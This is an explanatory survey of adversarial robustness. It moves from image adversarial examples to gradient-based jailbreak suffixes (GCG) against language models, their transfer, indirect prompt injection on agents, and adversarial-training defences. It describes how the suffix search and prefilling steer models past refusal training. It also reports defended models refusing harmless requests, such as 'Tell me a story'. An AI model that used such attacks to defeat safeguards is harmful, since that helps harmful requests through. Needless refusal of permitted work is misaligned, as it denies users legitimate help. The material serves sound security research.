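# Adversarial Suffixes and the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models

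## What did the panda image show, and why was text harder to attack?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model do what it should not. Researchers first studied such inputs closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. They found that a change too small for a person to notice could turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related weakness. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any input that makes a model comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, as stories or role-play, and generate others by computation. The best-known computed jailbreak is the adversarial suffix, a string of often meaningless text that an attacker adds after a request.

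Worst-case robustness means good behaviour on every input an attacker could supply within stated limits, including inputs no ordinary user would type. Computer vision researchers have pursued it for more than a decade. Most of the methods now used against language models come from their work, as does much of the pessimism about achieving this kind of robustness.

### The panda

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy at Google published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It includes a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint, noise-like pattern to the photograph, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

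One line of arithmetic produced the pattern:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. For each number in the image, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Training also uses gradients, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only plus or minus, so every number in the image moves up or down by exactly ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

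Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change matters because deep networks are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. Changing every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n, so the total shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel barely changes. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, a step of 0.007 moves the sum by more than 10. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The method is crude but works on many kinds of network, which is decent evidence for this explanation, though it does not rule out other causes.

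The same paper examined a finding that Szegedy and other colleagues had made a year earlier. An adversarial example computed on one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker develop an example on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker who can repaint a picture without limit can always fool a classifier, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than 8/255 of its full range. They have white-box access, which means they can see the network's weights and gradients, and they want the network to give any wrong label. The limit on colour changes approximates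 the requirement that the image still look the same to a person, and researchers use it because it is easy to compute with.

Even within such a bound, an attacker does not need to compute a new pattern for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would work on nearly all pictures. They went through 10,000 training images in turn. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they computed the smallest addition that would change the image's label, added it to the pattern, and trimmed the result to stay within a limit of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across six networks, the finished patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute them. The patterns also transferred between networks, but unevenly. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five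 networks, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed at most 47%.

### Training against the worst case

One remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training data and keep computing new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, and the error rate on their own single-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a stronger attack can take many steps.

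Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the threat model allows, δ is one such change, y is the correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep even that loss small. If the true maximum loss for an image is small, no allowed change to that image can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

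The true maximum loss is hard to find, so Mądry and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats a small version of the panda step many times and pulls the image back inside the bound after each step. To check whether this missed much, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that it did not rule out rare, worse points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they ran.

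### The record of image defences

That 46% has held up better than the results of most rival defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or useless, so the usual attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. One common design cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. With techniques like this, they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up, at 47% in the paper's test.

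An attack designed in this way, with knowledge of the defence it must beat, is called an adaptive attack. Within two years nearly every new defence paper included one, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen published defences, almost all of which their inventors had tested adaptively, and circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques, though no single attack would have worked on every one. Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, its inventors have to show that no attack works, but they had often reused an attack built for somebody else's defence.

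Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of both studies, described an extreme case in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. When he tested a defence from a top security conference with its inventors' own attack, the network's accuracy went up. He then reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Adversarial training is the defense that remains, now at much greater scale. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and corrects the scores when someone finds a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, with the bound of 8/255, an ordinary network gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and 0% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues now scores 44.04% under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024)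 holds the record of 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images. In October 2026 the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still gave their 74% as the state of the art. A rival method, MeanSparse, seemed to have passed it with 75.28%, the figure used in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but an adaptive attack has since cut MeanSparse's score to 73.10%.

So the best network is about twenty points less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on these images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

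Scale alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to many smaller runs and predicted that accuracy on attacked images would plateau near 90%, which would take roughly 10³⁰ operations to reach. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because some changes within the bound make the picture look like something else. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images.

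The weakness extends beyond small classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent on public image models to compute perturbations that misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about what a picture showed.

### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table and uses for all further calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then give it refusal training, using examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals, and the model learns to refuse similar requests it has not seen. Zico Kolter, who helped devise the best-known suffix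 attack, pointed out in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model and only adds a disposition not to reveal it.

An attacker can't directly apply the panda formula to overcome that disposition, because the formula relies on small changes, such as raising a pixel value from 120 to 121, and no token is a slightly altered version of another in that sense. Token embeddings are made of ordinary numbers, so an attacker with the model's weights can follow gradients to a list of numbers that produces the desired answer. But as Kolter explains, the result almost never matches the embedding of any real token, and a chatbot's user can submit only real tokens. Rounding to the nearest one tends to lose the effect. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because the open model Vicuna has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens,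 which makes about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

Gradients can still help identify which swaps are worth trying. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) used them to pick the character or word swap that would most increase a text classifier's error. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found "universal triggers", short strings that changed a model's output on many inputs. AutoPrompt (2020) used a similar search to find prompts that draw facts out of a model. None of these methods had to overcome refusal training.

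### Weak attacks or strong models?

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested whether two existing text attacks could make chat models produce toxic text. ARCA uses gradients to change one token at a time, while GBDA searches over token probabilities before choosing actual tokens. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into the user's part of a harmless conversation, but could not change the markers that the chat program places around each message. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. This criterion was crude, and at least one reply counted as a success even though the model swore and then said it was joking.

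The tests covered three models: GPT-2, an older model with no chat or refusal training; a version of LLaMA trained only for chat; and Vicuna, which builds on LLaMA and was also trained against harmful output. When the inserted tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

ARCA's low success rate on Vicuna may not be due to Vicuna's training, because a low rate can simply mean that the search failed. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA's success on LLaMA dropped to 2%, below the 6% it reached on Vicuna, even though LLaMA had no such training.

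To find out, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they knew had solutions. They took text that GPT-2 nearly always continues with the same token, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". Then they put up to a million different token strings in front of the text and recorded any that led to a rare continuation. For example, if the string opens a bracket just before "Barack", the model may close the bracket instead of writing "Obama". The attack then had to find any string that produced the rare token. Brute force had already found one, so a failure meant that the attack had missed a solution that existed.

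ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they reached 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these attacks mostly fail even where success is possible, their failure is very poor evidence of robustness. The experiment does not show that Vicuna had a hidden weakness, since it used harmless targets and GPT-2.

Images gave more direct evidence. The researchers attacked three open systems that read pictures as well as text, one of them in two versions. These systems convert a picture into embeddings and pass them to a language model alongside the embeddings of the user's words, so gradients can be computed from the reply back to the pixels. Gradient descent needs a single target, but a harmful reply can take many forms. The researchers therefore targeted only the opening words, having found that a model that begins a harmful reply generally continues it. Starting from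 random images, with no fixed bound on the change, projected gradient descent succeeded in 100% of cases on every system. One of them, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and nearly all the text attacks on Vicuna had failed.

Embeddings that defeat Vicuna's training therefore exist, but that doesn't guarantee that any sequence of real tokens has the same effect, because tokens cover only scattered points in the space that images can reach. Carlini and colleagues could not prove that such a sequence exists, but they conjectured that a better search over text would make aligned language models produce harmful output. A month later, Zou and colleagues published a search method that did so, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

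## How is an adversarial suffix found, and how widely does one work?

GCG finds a suffix by trial and error, using gradients to narrow down what to try. The attacker needs white-box access to at least one model. They add 20 placeholder tokens after a harmful request and keep swapping those tokens until the model starts to comply. Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that a better search would work, and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this one does. Some of the suffixes also worked on requests and models outside the search, but researchers still disagree about how widely suffixes transfer in this way.

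### What the search tries to achieve

The search needs a number to improve. Like Carlini and colleagues in their attacks through images, Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply. They chose an agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. If r is the request, s the suffix and t the target opening, GCG looks for the s that minimizes

L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

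Here p is the probability that the model begins its reply with exactly t. The model generates one token at a time, so p is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in t, each given everything before it. L is zero if the model is certain to open with t, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely.

The target restates the request to keep a suffix from succeeding by changing the subject. If the target were just "Sure", a suffix could ask for a joke instead, and the model would agree.

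When a model's reply starts with a few agreeing words, the rest of the answer tends to follow, because each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. In ordinary writing, instructions usually follow a sentence that promises them. Refusal training is meant to override this tendency, but it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, according to earlier work cited in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025). An attacker who can write the start of the reply can exploit this directly, a technique called prefilling. GCG suffixes get the model to produce the agreeing opening itself. They also seem to have a further effect, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many of them raise the success rate even when the reply already starts with an agreeing phrase.

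### One step of the search

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to swap one token of the suffix. To test a swap exactly, the attacker runs the model on the new text and computes L. Testing all 640,000 at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, leaving 5,120 candidates. It picks 512 of them at random, computes L exactly for each, and makes the swap that gives the lowest L. The next step starts from the new suffix.

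Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 exact tests, which cover fewer than one in 10⁸⁴ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

The exact tests are necessary because the gradient describes only what happens when a token's embedding moves a tiny distance towards another token's. A real swap goes the whole way, and L can change direction in between. Suppose the request is "Name a fruit", the target opening is "Banana", and the suffix is just two exclamation marks. The model now opens with "Banana" with probability 0.02, so L is 3.91, using natural logarithms. The numbers in this example are invented:

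| Swap | L estimated from the gradient | Tested probability of "Banana" | Exact L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First "!" becomes "yellow" | 1.41 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Second "!" becomes "curved" | 2.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Second "!" becomes "monkey" | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| First "!" becomes "tropical" | 3.31 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

"Yellow" ranks first on the gradient estimates, but it helps only a little because it also makes "Lemon" more likely. "Monkey" ranks third but turns out to be best, while "tropical" makes matters worse. HotFlip, which followed the gradient alone, would have chosen "yellow", whereas GCG chooses "monkey" and then computes new gradients for the new suffix.

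AutoPrompt also tested its candidates exactly, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tried swaps only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions, and this small change greatly improved the results. In one experiment, the search had to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. GBDA, one of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had found weak, never succeeded on either model.

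It is less clear how much the gradients contribute. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. This suggests that much of the attack's success comes from exact testing, though the result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because these attacks hid instructions in data that an AI agent reads.

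### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, each with its own agreeing opening, and minimized the sum of the 25 losses. They limited the size of each request's gradient before adding the gradients together, so that no single request could dominate. They started with one request and added another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. The sum can also include losses from several models. Adding their gradients is simple if the models share a vocabulary, as Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, do.

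On 100 new requests, a single suffix computed on Vicuna-7B worked 98% of the time, and one computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked 84% of the time. On Llama-2, the universal suffix did better than suffixes tailored to individual requests, which worked only 56% of the time.

A suffix computed for one request can also be universal, though the degree varies widely. Ben-Tov and colleagues computed 1,200 suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B, each for one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

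Searching for longer doesn't necessarily help. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested suffixes optimized for a single request on 29 other requests and found that those with a high final loss, the apparent failures, generalized better. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71.3% of the other requests. The proposed explanation is that a long search overfits the suffix to the wording of one request. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern across models. During a 500-step run, success on models not used in the search rose for the first half and then began to drop, although the loss continued to fall slightly.

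### The commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues' paper entered public debate because of its result on chatbots whose weights they could not see. They computed two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco models together, then tried them on 388 new requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
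| With the better Vicuna suffix | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The last row counts a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth, made by joining the three, did. An attacker can easily try four suffixes, so this is a reasonable measure of the risk to a developer, but it overstates how widely any one suffix works. The test was also harder on PaLM-2, a Google model, because its replies varied at random and Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of eight replies complied. Their text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which does not match their table.

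The joined suffix worked for 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which often asked the user to clarify. All five models are now old. Zou and colleagues also told the companies about the attack before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working.

### Does transfer hold up?

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed the broader claim. They computed three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 13 open models. Some suffixes transferred to some models, but no combination produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Transfer was weakest to models with preference training, which teaches a model from judgements about which of two answers is better. On three of these models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a suffix did not raise the average success rate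 at all.

Computing the suffixes on preference-trained models did not help much either. Suffixes computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even when computed directly against the larger model, three suffixes raised the success rate on it by only four percentage points on average.

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. According to Meade and colleagues, the earlier work looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success. That method can count a harmless answer as a success. In one of their examples, the model agreed to explain a theft but then gave tips on preventing one. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, and subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because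 25 of the roughly 500 requests in the original set mentioned bombs. A suffix that works on one of these may well work on the others, which would inflate the score.

A suffix's success rate also depends on chance. Meade and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with the original scoring and 25 randomly chosen requests. Their best of three suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 59.7% of new requests, compared with the published 84%, and the average was only 38.0%. The average describes a typical run of GCG, but an attacker can make many suffixes and keep the best. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 suffixes computed on Llama-2, each for one request, worked on 92% of all requests. Others in the same batch reached 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5. These results are compatible with the objection Meade and colleagues raised, which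 was that GCG does not find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist.

Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also had it, and Meade and colleagues confirmed that suffixes transferred to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had suggested that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Vicuna was in effect a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers working on images had long known that attacks transfer well between a model and its copy.

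Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained one open model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the original, even though the imitator had never trained on the original's answers to harmful requests. They repeated this with three pairs of models from different families. Imitation therefore increases transfer, but it may not be enough. Meade and colleagues had trained their own imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and suffixes from it and 20 other sources barely affected the original.

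The target's own robustness seems to matter at least as much. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested five open models and counted an attack as successful if the computed tokens worked either before or after the request. Tokens from the other four models succeeded 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama-2. Tokens computed on Llama-2 did best against Vicuna. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the more easily attacked Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction.

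Attacks other than GCG also show this pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition in which contestants planted instructions in the data that AI agents read. Attacks that had succeeded against a large Qwen model worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models transferred much more widely.

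Hofer and colleagues also tested whether GCG attacks transfer to newer models than those of 2023. They used Qwen3-4B to compute tokens that go before and after a planted instruction, and kept only cases in which the attack had worked at least once on that model. On Qwen3-4B, attacks made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and universal ones 47.5%. Success rates were between about 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen3 models, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since every attack had already worked on its source model, a failed search cannot explain the drop. The test measured whether an agent would carry out an unauthorized action, such as sending an email, not whether a model could be jailbroken. A model may resist such an action for different reasons than it refuses a harmful question.

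These results make the 2023 transfer rates seem favourable, because the source model had imitated one of the targets and several others were easier to attack than current models. Outsiders lack the weights needed to run GCG on current commercial models, so the results do not show whether a suffix computed directly on one would fail.

### Why some suffixes work on so many requests

A universal suffix has to affect something that many requests have in common. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced this to the last few tokens before the reply, where the chat program marks that the model's turn comes next. Information from the request and the suffix reaches these tokens through attention, which lets a language model combine information from earlier tokens at a later one.

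To test whether this route matters, they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma2-2B and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers. Nearly all of them then failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes had much less effect. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attempt into a failed attempt at the same request, and in most cases the model then complied.

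Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much each part of the input contributed to the attention output at the final marker. GCG suffixes contributed about one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution almost vanished in some layers. Across 350 suffixes, those that dominated more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The correlation persisted when they looked only at attempts the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

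They also changed GCG's objective to reward this dominance. Suffixes computed on one request then worked on a larger share of requests, though the gain varied widely by model. The average share rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Ball and colleagues studied the question using the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. They computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and found that the further a suffix pushed the activations away from refusal, the more likely it was to work on other requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a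 suffix would transfer from one to the other. When they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push away from refusal, the average success rate rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%, so the measure is more useful for predicting transfer than for finding suffixes that transfer.

The two accounts fit together, because if the suffix crowds out the request at the final markers, less of the information that would trigger a refusal reaches the point where the reply begins. But attention can't explain every computed jailbreak. Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG with the tokens placed before the request, and many of these attacks succeeded even though attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request.

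## What has adversarial training of language models achieved?

Adversarial training, the defence that has lasted for image classifiers, has also made computed suffixes far less effective against language models, at least small open ones. Many of the trained models are still vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak, and some refuse harmless requests.

The time needed to generate attacks limited adversarial training at first. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Adversarial training needs several attacks at every update, and each update changes the model, so suffixes found earlier may stop working. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had avoided this long computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but the results were poor.

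### Training on computed suffixes

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing old attacks. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each update it draws eight and improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, whereas a fresh attack would take hundreds. Every 50 updates it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

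R2D2 then adjusts the model's weights to lower the sum of three losses. If x is the attacked request and t is the harmful opening that the attack aims for, they are:

- away: −log(1 − p(t | x))
- toward: −log p(refusal | x)
- usefulness: the ordinary training loss on a set of harmless conversations

The away loss grows as the harmful opening becomes more likely, and the toward loss shrinks as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. Without the usefulness loss, the model could keep both losses low by refusing every request.

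Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the open model Mistral 7B, using the training recipe of the chat model Zephyr. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the finished model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, the model scored 6.0, and a comparable Mistral chat model scored 6.5.

R2D2 resisted every attack in the study better than Zephyr did, but its advantage was smaller against attacks unlike GCG. In two of these, PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks to give general protection.

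Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, soon reached a 100% success rate on the R2D2 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. They adapted a prompt to the model, then used random search to find a suffix that made it more likely to start its reply with a word of agreement. The search used the model's output probabilities and needed no gradients. R2D2's first published results, like those of many image defences, came from attacks that were not designed for it.

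### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A defender who controls the model can alter a prompt's embeddings directly instead of searching through tokens for an attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shifted the embeddings of a harmful request slightly to make a harmful reply more likely, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Finding the shift takes ten gradient steps of the kind used on the panda image. One such attack requires 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 to refresh one suffix in R2D2.

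Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 uses at least 299 times as much compute as their method over a whole training run. This assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacks each, numbers based on R2D2's public code. With the 500 updates and eight attacks per update that the HarmBench paper describes, R2D2 would use roughly 20 to 45 times as much.

The evidence that this training protects against real text is mainly experimental. One argument for expecting protection is that a suffix can affect the model only through embeddings, so a model that keeps refusing as its embeddings shift should also be harder to steer with tokens. But the protection isn't obvious, because the permitted shifts were small, mostly 5% to 10% of an embedding's average size, and a suffix adds new tokens instead of shifting the existing ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context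 Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the protection carries over to text.

When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training without perturbations, GCG's success rate barely changed, which is strong evidence that the protection comes from the attacks. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence because the models were all variants of one small model, Gemma, and the reported p-value implies that there were only about four of them.

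They then tested the trained models against attacks written in real text. On Zephyr, GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral, GCG's fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. These models were trained with CAT, a version of the method that also uses harmless conversations. Another version, CAPO, uses no such data and instead penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. After CAPO training, GCG, PAIR and a third attack failed against the small model Phi-3-Mini on all 40 test requests. With so few requests, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

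In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the perturbation deeper in the network. Their method, latent adversarial training, alters the activations, which are the numbers a model passes from layer to layer. They started from evidence that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Inner layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them might trigger a suppressed behaviour that none of the attack text used in training would. The model can then learn to refuse even when the behaviour is active.

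They perturbed four layers, along with the embeddings, and compared the result with plain refusal training on the same kind of data:

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Extra refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 99.8% |

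Most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from the extra refusal training alone, while the improvement against PAIR required the perturbations. On Llama 2, the method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2 and matched or beat it on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

### Robust models that refuse too much

A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust, so attack success rates mean little without a test on harmless requests. Common benchmarks can miss excessive refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually run knowledge tests such as MMLU without the markers that a chat program places around messages, and a model may refuse far more often with them. When the markers were included, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, Zephyr with embedding training refused 217, and the original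 Zephyr refused none.

They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the HarmBench training data, which consists largely of commands. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and asking politely could also get it to answer a harmful request. It had apparently learned to treat the grammar of a command as a sign of harm. Training on suffixes does not always make a model refuse so many harmless requests. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama 2, the model answered 93.8% of a different harmless set.

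In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retested the main methods on Zephyr. They counted the model as failing on a request if any attack in their set succeeded, which is closer to worst-case robustness than an average over attacks. They also measured needless refusals on the 40 harmless commands and on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Zephyr 7B | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless commands answered | XSTest questions answered |
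| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 77.5% | 30% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5% | 70% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Activations | 45% | 97.5% | 95% | 93.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15% | 97.5% | 74% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but another attack worked on 31 of the 40 harmful requests. The results in the activations row are much worse than those of Sheshadri and colleagues, though the version they released for Llama 3 did better, with 40% of requests succeeding under at least one attack. The results therefore depend heavily on the base model and the training settings. They also depend heavily on the details of the attack. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to R2D2 in this test, but on 60% in the table published by Xhonneux and colleagues.

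### Covering more kinds of attack

MixAT, the method in the last row, first rewords the harmful request with persuasive language and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. This trains the model on small shifts around many phrasings instead of one. Adding GCG suffixes to the training cut the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, but it took eight times as much compute, and the model then answered only 56.4% of XSTest questions. MixAT also reduced usefulness more on Llama 3, where the trained model answered 40% of XSTest questions, compared with 98% for the undefended model.

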